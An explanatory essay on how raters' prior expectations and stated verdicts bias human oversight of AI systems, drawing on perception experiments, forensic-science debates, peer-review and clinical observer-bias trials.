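# Prior Commitments by Human Raters as a Bias in AI Oversight

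## What is a prior commitment, and where do AI raters make one?

A prior commitment is an expectation or verdict that a person forms or states before seeing all the evidence they have to judge. Companies that build AI systems rely on people to compare chatbot answers, try to provoke models into harmful behaviour, and decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. Anyone who does such work is a rater, whether their job title is annotator, red-teamer, debate judge or safety reviewer.

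Raters usually have opinions about a model before they evaluate it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) observe in *Confirmation bias* that even a highly trained rater may assume a model is very capable, because otherwise no one would pay for the evaluation. Such an opinion may change how the rater reads the evidence, and other people may then rely on the rater's judgement without knowing what influenced it.

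### Where judgement runs ahead of the evidence

Preference data record which of two AI responses a rater judged better. Developers use them to train models, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, raters rank outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, developers combine the rankings where several people judged the same output. Third, they use the resulting rankings to build a reward model, which scores any response as the raters would. Fourth, they adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher.

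The rater only reads a prompt and two responses and marks a point on a scale. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales without one, and notes that developers often reduce the rating to a binary choice between the two responses for training. The training data then doesn't distinguish a rater who barely leaned towards one response from a rater who was certain.

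A rater can form a judgement before she has considered all the evidence. If she thinks she knows the answer to a question, she favours that answer before reading either response. Lambert also mentions prefix bias, in which the opening of a response influences the choice too much. In long conversations where raters choose at every turn, the chat usually continues from the chosen answer, so an early choice determines what the rater sees next. Someone who asks a loaded question has already shown which answer they want, and Lambert relays an open question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also rate the replies.

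A model's name can also create an expectation in a rater. Hiding such information is called blinding. Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two chatbots, hides the names until after the vote. Visitors can also pick two named models to compare, but those votes don't count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Developers can test unreleased models on the site under anonymous labels, as Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* explains. *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a study of how students judge AI answers about digital circuits, deliberately did not use blinding. The students chose which models to compare and knew which was which, because the researchers wanted brand recognition to influence their judgments.

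Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave to find its faults. A red-teamer starts out suspecting a fault, which is part of the job and not in itself a bias. But someone has to decide beforehand which faults to look for. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners and concluded that people in this field construct "harmfulness" through their choices of prompts, categories and metrics. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. The instructions ranged from a general request to make the AI behave badly to a single named risk with its own list of subcategories, and in their view the wording limits which harms an exercise can find. Some exercises give prompting, judging and reporting to separate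 roles. When one person does both the attacking and the judging, that person decides whether their own prediction that an attack would work was correct.

In a safety review, reviewers judge whether a developer should go on to train, use or release a model, given what is known about its risks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists several kinds of evidence, including model evaluations, outside research, market analyses, expert consultation and monitoring after release. Some developers set the evidence out as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

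A plan to release the model often exists before much of this evidence does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a two-week pause in some training of models "intended for deployment" while staff tested and hardened the company's research environments. OpenAI intended to deploy the models before these checks were complete. This doesn't show that the intention influenced anyone, and OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence. Still, a reviewer who finds a fault in such a model also has a release schedule to contradict.

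### Four ways to commit

Suppose a rater, Nadia, has to compare two models, A and B, on twenty programming tasks and record which is better. She has used A at home and liked it.

If a rater thinks A will probably win and keeps this to herself, she has only an expectation, and nobody will notice if she drops it. If she types "A, 70%" into a form or tells her team leader, it becomes a stated expectation. Her belief is the same, but there is now a record that her later judgement will either match or contradict.

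Or suppose she reads five of the twenty tasks, records a verdict for A, and then reads the other fifteen. She has more reason to stick to this verdict than to one based on reputation, because she has seen both models' work. The problem arises if she reads the last fifteen tasks less fairly than the first five.

A criteria commitment fixes the standards of judgement in advance and leaves the verdict open. Before opening the first task, Nadia writes down that a working program beats a broken one, and that between two working programs the shorter wins. She hasn't said which model will come out ahead. (She could still cheat a little. If she knows that A writes short programs, her second rule is a vote for A in disguise.)

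Raters and researchers often skip this step. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 red-teaming papers and finds that researchers often took their criterion for a successful attack from an earlier dataset, classifier or judge prompt without stating it. Changing the evaluator or cutoff could change the measured success rate on identical model outputs, and in one comparison it changed which model looked more robust. The review's own human labels came from a single annotator, who used a criterion set after a pilot round. This falls somewhere between committing to a criterion in advance and deciding on one along the way.

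### When a prior is rational

Having an expectation isn't a mistake. If A has beaten B on most earlier programming tests, Nadia would be foolish to start from even odds. What matters is how far she moves when she sees the evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the answer:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if A is better, divided by its probability if B is better. Nadia starts 70% sure that A is better, which is odds of 7 to 3. The programs she reads are three times as probable if B is better, so the ratio is 1/3. Her new odds are 7/3 × 1/3 = 7/9, and the probability that A is better is 7/(7 + 9), or about 44%.

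A colleague who started at 50% and read the same programs should end at 25%. They now differ by 19 percentage points, though neither has made a mistake. So a final judgement that leans towards what the rater expected does not prove bias. The test for bias is whether she would have given the same weight to equally strong evidence on the other side. Three-to-one evidence in favour of A should have taken her from 70% to 87.5%.

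Against this benchmark it is easier to tell three biases apart, which people tend to run together.

Confirmation bias means seeking evidence that agrees with what one already believes, or giving such evidence more weight. Nadia checks B's programs closely for bugs and skims A's. When the evidence favours A, she counts it in full, and her confidence in A rises to 87.5%. When it favours B, she treats three-to-one evidence as if it were three to two, so her confidence in A falls to 61% instead of 44%.

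Anchoring means adjusting too little from a starting value, whether one's own or someone else's. If Nadia is anchored, she discounts evidence on both sides, stopping at 61% when it is against A and at 78% when it is for A. An anchor can be a belief or just a stray number on the screen. An experiment that only shows raters evidence against their first view can't distinguish anchoring from confirmation bias, because both would leave Nadia at 61%.

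Automation bias means accepting a machine's answer with too little scrutiny. Model B's response ends with the claim that the program passes all tests, and Nadia doesn't run it. She may have had no opinion of B beforehand, or even a low one. In practice the biases mix, especially when people judge a system they believe knows more than they do. Recchia and colleagues expect misplaced deference to become more likely in that situation.

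### One prior, counted ten times

Even if Nadia shows none of these biases and updates perfectly, her prior can still do damage, because someone will combine her rating with others.

Forensic scientists have argued about this for years. *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?* (Thompson, 2011) describes a hypothetical fingerprint analyst who is unsure whether two prints match, learns that the suspect has confessed, and then reports a match. Confessions are usually true, so knowing about this one makes the analyst more likely to be right. But the jury will also hear about the confession, and will treat it and the fingerprint match as independent evidence even though the confession influenced the analyst's report. Thompson calls this the criminalist's paradox, because the analyst makes the court more likely to be wrong by trying to be right. He cites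 the case of Josiah Sutton, a young Texan wrongly convicted of rape. The victim knew about the DNA result when she testified, and the DNA analyst knew that she had identified Sutton, so each faulty piece of evidence may have strengthened the other.

The same thing can happen to a dataset. Suppose Nadia is one of ten raters who all start out 70% sure of A, perhaps because they all read the same launch announcement. Each reads a different set of tasks, so their evidence is independent, and each reports her posterior honestly. If whoever runs the study treats the reports as independent findings and multiplies the odds, the shared prior is counted ten times instead of once.

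| Evidence each rater sees | Each rater's posterior for A | Pooled odds, prior counted once | Pooled odds, prior counted ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 for B | 44% | about 25,000 to 1 for B | about 12 to 1 for B |
| 2 to 1 for B | 54% | about 440 to 1 for B | about 5 to 1 for A |

With three-to-one evidence, the pooled result still points to B but has lost nearly all its strength. With two-to-one evidence, it wrongly points to A, because all ten raters reported that A was probably better even though each had seen evidence for B.

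Most preference data record choices, not probabilities, and in a choice the rater's prior acts as a threshold. A rater who starts at 7 to 3 for A will pick A unless the evidence against it is stronger than about 2.3 to 1. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, fitted a model to data on fingerprint examiners' accuracy and used it to calculate how shifting their threshold changes the strength of a reported match as evidence. At the examiners' usual threshold, a reported match is about 500 times as likely when the prints share a source as when they don't. Lowering the threshold by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation halves that ratio, and lowering it by about one standard deviation reduces the ratio to 39, because false matches multiply much faster than true ones.

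Thompson also gives a test, taken from a US forensic commission, for what an examiner should know. Information is relevant to the task if it changes how probable the evidence is under one of the hypotheses. It is relevant that a print came from a curved surface, but not that the suspect confessed, since a confession affects only the prior. By the same test, a rater should know that a response was cut off by a length limit, but doesn't need the model's name or release date to judge whether the program works.

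Some forensic scientists object to withholding context from examiners because, they argue, it makes examiners more accurate. Sikorski and Gebharter (2025), in *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, grant that this can be true but hold that it misses the point, since a judge who has both reports needs them to be independent. They admit that nobody has tested the harm to real verdicts, and the case for it rests partly on simulation. Whether to withhold context also depends on who makes the final decision. A physician making the final diagnosis should use everything she knows, and so, presumably, should the person who approves a model's release. An annotator, by contrast, supplies one input among thousands. Gebharter and Sikorski (2026), in *The relevance principle from a causal perspective*, think the reasoning extends to any science that relies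 on expert evaluations, though they distinguish a decision-maker who understands how the reports are related from one who assumes they are independent.

People who train models on preference data are mostly in the latter position. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) lists what such datasets usually contain: prompts, responses, labels, often timestamps, and sometimes rater identifiers. They usually don't record what the rater saw earlier, so nobody can divide out a shared prior afterwards. The paper is about stress among annotators, but the same statistics apply to prior commitments. Raters' leanings average out over many labels if they are independent and scatter evenly around a stable preference, but collecting more labels won't remove a leaning that most raters share.

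How much this matters depends on what the labels are for. Coyne distinguishes between annotators who extend the designers' judgement, those who supply independent evidence, and those who have some authority to decide because they represent the public. A shared prior most clearly harms labels meant as independent evidence. Designers who want annotators to copy their standards will welcome some shared views, but even they would hardly want annotators to share a guess about which model wins.

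### Two symptoms, and a direct test

If a prior commitment distorts judgement, it should show in one of two ways.

A rater weighs evidence selectively when she gives a finding that agrees with her commitment more weight than she would give the same finding if it disagreed. This is a fault in reasoning no matter how strong her prior is.

Inconsistent ratings of equal items occur when identical or equally good items get different ratings and only the rater's expectation has changed. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* recounts an early forensic experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. This figure needs to be compared with how often examiners change their judgements without such information, because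 people also change their minds for no reason. A perfectly rational rater can also show this symptom, because her prior will tip the rating when the evidence is unclear. The symptom means that the rater's expectation affected the data, which is bad for the dataset even if she reasoned well.

Asking raters whether a prior commitment swayed them won't establish whether it did. Thompson recalls a consumer study in which shoppers tended to judge the rightmost pair of socks the best. They praised the socks and denied that position had affected their judgment.

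A direct test would have to randomly assign raters either to state an expectation before seeing the evidence or to do a neutral task of the same length. Both groups should hold the same beliefs on average, so a difference between them would show the effect of stating an expectation rather than merely having one. The experimenters would also have to randomise whether the evidence agrees or disagrees with the rater's expectation, to tell selective weighing from anchoring. Repeating some items without telling the raters would measure consistency. Further groups could give a verdict halfway through, or write down criteria without giving a verdict.

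No published experiment seems to have done this with AI raters. The students in *Human-AI Interaction* picked their own pairs of models, so those who favoured a brand could choose to see it. Recchia and colleagues come closer. In their first study, 192 people gave probabilities for the possible answers to hard questions before and after talking to a language model, so we can see how far each person moved. But every participant gave a first estimate. The researchers instead randomised whether people first read arguments for both answers, and how they were paid.

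## Does committing to a judgement change how people weigh later evidence?

Nobody has directly tested whether committing to a judgement changes how human raters of AI weigh later evidence, but psychologists have run similar tests on people judging moving dots, tilted lines and strings of numbers. Few people have prior opinions about such things, so the commitment forms during the experiment. The researchers also know exactly how strong the later evidence is, so they can calculate what an unbiased person would answer.

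### Half the evidence, a choice, then the rest

*Confirmation bias through selective overweighting of choice-consistent evidence* (Talluri, Urai and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which ten people watched a cloud of dots drift across a screen for three quarters of a second, in an overall direction that was hard to make out. Each participant pressed a button to say whether the cloud had moved clockwise or counterclockwise of a reference line, then saw a second cloud and estimated the average direction of the two.

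The experimenters chose the second cloud's direction independently of the first, so a participant who had answered "clockwise" had no reason to expect the same answer for the second cloud. The correct estimate gives both clouds equal weight. Talluri and colleagues also reanalysed an older experiment in which 21 people saw eight numbers, judged whether their average was above or below 50, saw eight more numbers, and estimated the average of all sixteen.

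They described the final estimate as a weighted sum:

estimate = w₁ × first half + w₂ × second half + random error

In an ordinary model of this kind, w₂ is a single number. Their model lets it take two values, one for trials where the second half falls on the side the person chose and another for trials where it falls on the opposite side. They call this selective gain because the choice raises or lowers the weight given to later evidence depending on which side that evidence supports. The difference between the two values measures confirmation bias.

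Here is an example with invented numbers. Nadia, the rater comparing models A and B, scores the evidence so that positive numbers favour A. The first half of her tasks comes out at +2, and she declares for A. The second half comes out at −4. Her weight for the first half is 0.5. Her weight for the second half is 0.5 if it agrees with her choice and 0.2 if it doesn't. Her estimate is

0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × (−4) = +0.2

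With equal weights she would have got

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1

So she reports that A is slightly ahead, although B is clearly ahead. If the second half had come out at +4, her estimate would have been +3, which is correct. Anyone who checked her work only when the later evidence agreed with her would find nothing wrong.

The real participants showed this pattern in both tasks, giving the second half of the evidence more weight when it agreed with their choice than when it disagreed. In the dot task, they also gave the second cloud more weight than the first when it agreed with their choice, and less weight than the first when it disagreed.

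A choice could also bias the estimate more simply, by pushing it a fixed distance towards the chosen side whatever the later evidence is. Suppose the push is 0.6. If Nadia's second half comes out at −2, a fixed push with equal weights and selective gain both give +0.6, so that result can't separate the two explanations. But if the second half worsens from −2 to −4, the estimate falls by a full point under a fixed push and by only 0.4 under selective gain, because selective gain reduces the weight given to contrary evidence and a fixed push doesn't.

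Talluri and colleagues therefore checked how well people's estimates distinguished second clouds whose directions differed by ten degrees. People distinguished them better on the side they had chosen, which a fixed push can't explain. A fixed push seems to have affected some participants' estimates as well.

The data from nine of the ten people fitted less well with the alternative explanation that the choice had no effect and that slow drifts in perception affected both the choice and the estimate. The fit was also worse when the researchers defined agreement by the first cloud's true direction instead of the participant's judgement of it. So when people misjudged the first cloud, their mistaken judgement seems to have affected how they treated the second.

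### Seen but not used

When contrary evidence has too little effect on a person's judgement, they may not have taken it in, or they may have taken it in and not used it. A fix that relies on people reweighing the evidence can work only in the second case.

Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, tried to tell these apart by recording the brain's magnetic activity during a similar task. Thirty people watched twelve small discs flash up in quick succession at different angles, then used a joystick to estimate the centre of the distribution the angles were drawn from. After the sixth disc, participants in some trials judged whether the centre lay to the left or right of a reference line. In other trials, they instead saw a cue naming one side, and they knew this cue was correct 75% of the time.

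The researchers measured how well each disc's position predicted the final estimate. Before the choice or cue, discs that agreed with it counted as much as discs that disagreed. Immediately afterwards, agreeing discs counted for more. In the ambiguous trials used for this analysis, the cue was right more often than people's own choices (67% against 59%). The effect was still stronger after people's own choices, apparently because they trusted a judgement more when it was their own.

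The brain recordings suggest that participants registered the disagreeing discs. Activity in a visual region towards the back of the brain carried roughly as much information about the position of a disagreeing disc as of an agreeing one. But less of the information about disagreeing discs influenced the final estimate. People whose brain activity showed a larger effect of this kind also tended to give more biased answers. The evidence that people registered both kinds of disc equally well was strong for trials with a cue but weak for trials with a choice, where brain activity carried, if anything, more information about the disagreeing discs.

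Park and colleagues conclude that people have room to correct themselves, perhaps with the right incentives, because the information is still there to use. They didn't test any incentives, so this is speculative. There is also reason not to panic about the bias, since it appeared only in the seventh and eighth discs, which together took about a third of a second, and was no longer detectable by the ninth. An annotator may spend minutes reading after forming a first view, and nobody knows whether her bias would last proportionally longer, fade as quickly as it did here, or return each time she restated the view to herself.

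In AI evaluation, a model's name on the screen is a similar cue, an outside hint that is usually, but not always, informative. Blinding raters to the name removes the hint but not a judgement they have already made.

### Treating one's own verdict as a fact

In *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference*, Luu and Stocker (2018) suggest that after people make a judgement, they reason as if it were true. This could explain why people give a judgement more credit when it is their own, without assuming that they do so out of pride.

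In their first experiment, five people saw an array of tilted lines, said whether its overall tilt was clockwise or counterclockwise of a boundary, and then reproduced the tilt as accurately as they could. The participants saw no new evidence between the two answers, but their estimates were still biased away from the boundary, towards the side they had just named. When the true tilt was close to the boundary, the estimates clustered on either side of it, with few in between.

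Suppose Nadia has finished reading and is unsure how large A's lead is. She gives a 30% chance to +3, 30% to +1, 20% to −1 and 20% to −3. Her best estimate is the probability-weighted average, +0.4. Asked to name a winner, she picks A, which is reasonable because A is 60% likely to be ahead. If she then treats "A is ahead" as settled, she rules out the two negative possibilities, and her estimate rises to +2 even though she has learned nothing new.

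This is plainly a mistake in Nadia's case, but Luu and Stocker point out that it has the benefit of keeping people from contradicting themselves. By the time people gave their estimate, two or three seconds had passed and their memory of the lines had faded. Someone who started again from a faded memory would quite often give an estimate on the opposite side from their earlier answer. Participants did this in only about 4% of trials, which unsteady hands and lapses such as pressing the wrong button can account for. The drawback is that people who never contradict their first answer can't discover at the second step that it was wrong.

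In another experiment, the researchers told people in advance, always correctly, which side the tilt would be on. The resulting bias was very similar to the bias after people's own judgements. Park and colleagues found a stronger effect for people's own choices than for a cue, perhaps because their cue was wrong a quarter of the time. Together, the results suggest that people treat their own uncertain verdict rather like certain information from someone else, and trust it more than a hint they know to be unreliable. However, Luu and Stocker's three experiments included only nine people in total.

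When Talluri and colleagues extended the explanation to the new evidence in their experiment, a second cloud of dots, it reproduced the difference in sensitivity but fitted people's overall estimates poorly.

If the same thing happens with text, it would affect a common type of rating form, in which the rater first picks the better response and then scores how much better it is. Raters would tend to exaggerate the margin, particularly in close cases. The score could be too extreme even if the choice was good.

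### Choosing what to look at

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what people saw. Raters usually have some control over what they see, because they can reread one response, test one program, or follow up on one suspicious answer.

Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues (2022), in *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, showed people two patches of dots and asked which contained more. Participants answered and rated their confidence. They then had four seconds to look at the patches again, one at a time, switching as they liked, before answering a second time. Looking longer at either patch had no obvious advantage, because the task was to compare them. But the 28 people in the analysis spent more time on the patch they had chosen, especially when they had been more confident. The larger the share of time they spent on that patch, the less likely they were to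 change their answer.

A belief seems to direct attention, which then strengthens the belief. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with eye-tracking, with 18 people in the final analysis. In one session, participants again looked where they liked and again favoured the patch they had chosen. In the other, the experimenters fixed the viewing times, showing one patch three times as long as the other in two thirds of the trials. In that session, uneven viewing was no longer linked to sticking with the first answer.

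Kaanders and colleagues take this to mean that evidence affects people more when they have sought it out themselves. But in the fixed sessions, where participants didn't control how long they saw each patch, looking longer at a patch didn't make them stick to their answer. Those sessions are the cleaner test, since people who choose freely may look longer at a patch because they are already inclined to pick it again. Looking longer would then be a result of the commitment and wouldn't strengthen it. The screen also highlighted the chosen patch throughout, which may have drawn their eyes to it.

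Free viewing also did no clear harm. People changed their minds equally often in the two sessions, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly. The designer of a rating tool could reasonably record which response a rater reopens, as a sign of which way she leans. The experiment gives much less reason to think that making her spend equal time on both responses would change her verdict.

### Does stating a view add anything to holding one?

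If typing a verdict into a form itself biases raters, an organisation can reduce the bias by not asking for early verdicts. Otherwise, leaving the question off the form only hides the problem.

The best laboratory evidence comes from trials that the 2018 analysis of the dot and number tasks left out. In these trials, people responded to a signal after the first half by pressing a meaningless button instead of reporting a choice. *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* (Talluri, Urai and colleagues, 2021) compared them with trials in which people did report a choice. Participants didn't know which kind of trial they were in until the first half was over, so they had the same reason to pay attention to it in both.

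When people made a real choice halfway through the evidence, they relied more on the first half, whereas after a meaningless button press they relied more on the second. Making a choice therefore increased the weight of early evidence and reduced the weight of late evidence. The two weights added up to about the same total in both cases, as if people were dividing a fixed amount of attention, and their final estimates tracked the true average about equally well. People with a greater overall loss of sensitivity to late evidence also showed more confirmation bias.

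This is close to a direct test, since it compares people who gave a verdict with the same people doing something neutral. But people can still privately make up their minds when all they have to do is press a meaningless button. Luu and Stocker reanalysed another group's experiment in which nobody had to name a side and found the same two clumps of estimates, which suggests that people had silently picked a side anyway. So asking for a verdict may matter because it makes people state a view, or because it makes some of them form one.

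A much older experiment, reported in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), varied how people recorded their view. Deutsch and Gerard used a task from the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which a student says which of three lines matches a given line. The task is easy, but on two thirds of the rounds everyone else gives the same wrong answer. The 101 students did this either face to face with the experimenters' accomplices or alone in booths, where lights supposedly showed the others' answers. Some just answered when their turn came, while others wrote down their answer before learning what anyone else thought.

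The students had 24 chances to follow the others into an error. On average they did so this many times:

| What the student did before hearing the others | Errors in booths | Errors face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Wrote on a pad and wiped it after each round | 3.90 | not tried |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet that nobody collected | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Wrote on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 1.38 | 2.52 |

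Even a note that nobody else would see reduced the errors by about a third. A lasting note reduced them by more than three quarters, and signing it made no further difference. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people stick to their statements to save face. Deutsch and Gerard guessed that students with unsigned sheets felt as if someone might look at them. Having their answers in front of them may also have reminded students what they had seen.

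In this experiment, commitment made people more accurate because the students' first answers were nearly always right and the later evidence was deliberately wrong. Nobody tested what would have happened if the others had been correct. The students' reluctance to change their answers would then presumably have made them less accurate, and the same applies to a rater who has written down a wrong first impression. When several people in an organisation review the same model, a written verdict helps a reviewer keep a correct judgement if the group disagrees, but it also makes her less likely to correct a mistaken one.

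The groups in the booths had only 11 to 13 students each. The students who wrote nothing may also have heard the others before settling on their own answers, so again the difference may come partly from forming a view and not just from recording it.

Psychologists have traditionally explained the effects of commitment by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of doing or believing things that don't fit together. On this theory, someone who argues for a position should come to agree with it more if they felt free to refuse. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and Vaidis (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, discuss a replication that supports only part of this. People who wrote an essay against their own view did shift towards the essay's position, compared with people who wrote on a neutral topic. But how much choice they were given about writing it made no significant difference. So arguing for a position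 in writing may change the writer's mind even when they don't feel responsible for the argument. If so, asking raters for a written justification would be riskier than asking them to tick a box, though I know of no experiment comparing the two.

### Readers with convictions

A rater who has argued about AI for years has more at stake than someone judging dots. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters crime, one that seemed to confirm their view and one that seemed to refute it. Both groups found the results and procedures of the study that supported their view more convincing, which psychologists call biased assimilation. The two groups' views were also further apart after reading the studies than before.

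In two experiments reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996), people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, worked harder to refute them, and then judged them weaker. Nadia does the same when she searches B's programs closely for bugs but skims A's. In the dot-patch experiments, by contrast, people looked longer at the option they favoured. Reading time alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a rater is being fair, because she may spend longer on a response to enjoy it or to find fault with it.

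People can find a study more convincing because it agrees with them without being biased. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime. She thinks that half of all studies are sound and report the truth, and that the other half are flawed and equally likely to find deterrence or not. Applying the same rule to every study, she should put the chance that a study is sound at 62% if it finds deterrence and 29% if it doesn't, because a result that surprises her is more likely to come from a flawed study.

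After reading one study of each kind, however, this reader should be back at 80% rather than at a more extreme view, because the two studies cancel out. The growing gap between the two sides therefore seems to be better evidence of bias than their ratings of the studies. But Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that people who evaluate evidence without bias can still move apart.

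The growing gap is also the less reliable finding. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four follow-up studies and found substantial biased assimilation of essays on two controversial issues. They also found polarisation in people's own reports of how their attitudes to capital punishment had changed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) distinguishes between people who moved from a moderate view to an extreme one and people who moved from no view to a moderate one. It concludes that the move from moderate to extreme is real but infrequent.

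None of these studies assigned beliefs at random, so supporters and opponents may have differed in other ways that affected how they read the evidence. The findings still give a reason to be careful with a rater's opinion of a test. If a rater calls an evaluation badly designed after learning that her favoured model failed it, her criticism may be correct, but it isn't independent of the result.

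### A trial that found no anchoring

A randomised trial with expert reviewers and a realistic task conflicts with the findings above. Computer science conferences let authors reply to their reviews, and authors complain that the replies achieve little. At NeurIPS 2016, a large AI conference, only 9.8% of review scores changed after authors replied. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) ran the trial, *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, to find out whether reviewers were anchored to their first scores.

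They recruited 108 researchers, all doctoral students or PhDs with a recent publication, and had each review the same invented paper during a video call. Half were a control group, who saw an animated figure in which the paper's method raised a score from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale, its main result. The other half saw the animation frozen on its first frame, where the score rose only to 2.23. After these reviewers had scored the paper, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page, and invited them to revise their reviews. If they were anchored, their revised scores should have stayed below the control group's.

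| Average score | Frozen figure | After the correction | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores caught up almost completely with the control group's. A randomly chosen control reviewer had a 50% chance of having given a higher overall score than a randomly chosen reviewer from the other group, counting ties as half. The chance was 49% for the "evaluation" score, which covers how well a paper's evidence supports its conclusions and which the frozen figure affected most.

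After the correction, the 95% confidence interval for the overall score runs from 40% to 61%. It includes the 59% found before the correction, so the trial can't exclude a remaining gap in overall scores as large as the one the frozen figure originally caused. The evaluation score is more informative, because the same comparison gave 64% before the correction and the interval afterwards ends at 59%. Reviewers clearly revised that score, though the trial could have missed a smaller anchoring effect. Liu and colleagues had planned for enough people to detect a difference of a quarter of a point in the overall score, but scores varied more than they expected.

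Only 15 of the 54 reviewers changed their overall score, and 22 changed their evaluation score. The average may also hide a difference between people. Reviewers who felt fairly confident ended with exactly the same average as their counterparts in the control group, while unconfident reviewers ended about half a point lower than theirs. That gap could easily be chance, because each group had only 13 unconfident reviewers.

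If the result is right, it needn't contradict the laboratory findings, because the later evidence was of a different kind. In the laboratory, a second cloud of dots adds to the first, and the participant has to decide how much each should count. Here the working animation replaced the frozen one, so nobody had to weigh the old figure against the new, and selective weighting could have little effect. The correction was also unambiguous and came with an instruction to revise.

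The reviewers also had no reason to defend themselves, because they had judged the figure correctly as they saw it and a web page problem had frozen it. A rater who missed a bug has to admit the mistake. Liu and colleagues' reviewers also had no audience, as real reviewers do, and the paper suggests that people may defend their first position more when colleagues can see it. Expertise may have helped too, since researchers are used to revising their opinions of papers, but the trial had no novices for comparison.

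Liu and colleagues' design is the closest existing one to the test that is still missing for people who rate AI responses. Their control group judged the complete evidence with no earlier verdict to revise, whereas Recchia and colleagues took a first estimate from everyone. An AI version could show raters a response cut short by a display fault, collect a rating, and then reveal the rest, while a control group rates the full response from the start. Each person would need to rate many responses, not just one. In half of them the missing part should make the response worse, since reviewers in the original trial only had reason to raise their scores. A third group could read the shortened response without rating it before seeing the rest. Comparing that group with the raters who recorded an early rating would separate the effect of recording a verdict from that of forming a first impression.

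## How far do expectations shift ratings when raters are not blinded?

Raters often form expectations from information outside the item they are judging, such as a model's name, its place in a ranking, or a colleague's report that the model failed an earlier test. Researchers can measure how much blinding matters by having some people judge an item with this information and others judge the same item without it. Much of the evidence comes from medicine.

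### The same patients, judged twice

In a clinical trial, some patients get a new treatment and others get a standard treatment, a placebo or nothing. An assessor then judges how each patient is doing. If she knows who got the new treatment, she may see more improvement in those patients because she hopes or expects that it works. Medical researchers call this observer bias.

In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) looked for trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same patients. They found 21 with usable results, covering 4,391 patients. The assessors gave yes-or-no verdicts, for example on whether a wound had healed.

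Here is how the measure works, with invented numbers. A trial has 100 patients with wounds in each group. Blinded assessors find 40 unhealed wounds in the treatment group and 50 in the control group. The odds of failure are 40 to 60 with the treatment and 50 to 50 without it, which gives an odds ratio of 0.67. (Below 1, the treatment looks helpful.) Unblinded assessors agree about the control group but find only 30 unhealed wounds among the treated patients, so their odds ratio is 0.43. Dividing the unblinded figure by the blinded one gives a ratio of odds ratios:

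0.43 / 0.67 = 0.64

Across 21 trials, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was on average 0.64 times the odds ratio from blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). A ratio of 1 would mean that blinding made no difference. Unblinded assessors therefore exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average, although individual trials varied widely.

In the invented trial, the two kinds of assessor disagree about only 10 patients out of 200, or 5%. In the median real trial, reclassifying an even smaller share, 3%, would have removed the bias. Blinded and unblinded assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients, and most of their disagreements cancelled out. A company that checks its annotators only by how often they agree could easily miss a bias like this, because a few errors in the same direction bias the result more than many errors in different directions.

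Unblinded assessors were also more lenient towards everyone, recording 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treatment groups. Only the difference between those two figures distorts the comparison between treatment and control.

The bias did not always favour the new treatment. In one trial that compared a new oral form of a drug with the established intravenous form, it probably favoured the older one. Assessors seem to lean towards whatever they expect to work, so a rater who distrusts new models could be biased against them.

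In *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013) compared blinded and unblinded assessors in 16 trials, with 2,854 patients, where ratings were scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts. They expressed each treatment's effect as a standardised difference, the gap between the treated and control groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely patients' scores vary. The unblinded estimate differed from the blinded one by −0.23 (−0.40 to −0.06), with negative numbers meaning that unblinded assessors saw more benefit. On an illness scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, they would have credited the treatment with an extra 2.3 points. Unblinded assessment made the average treatment look 68% more effective, though the interval runs from 14% to 230%.

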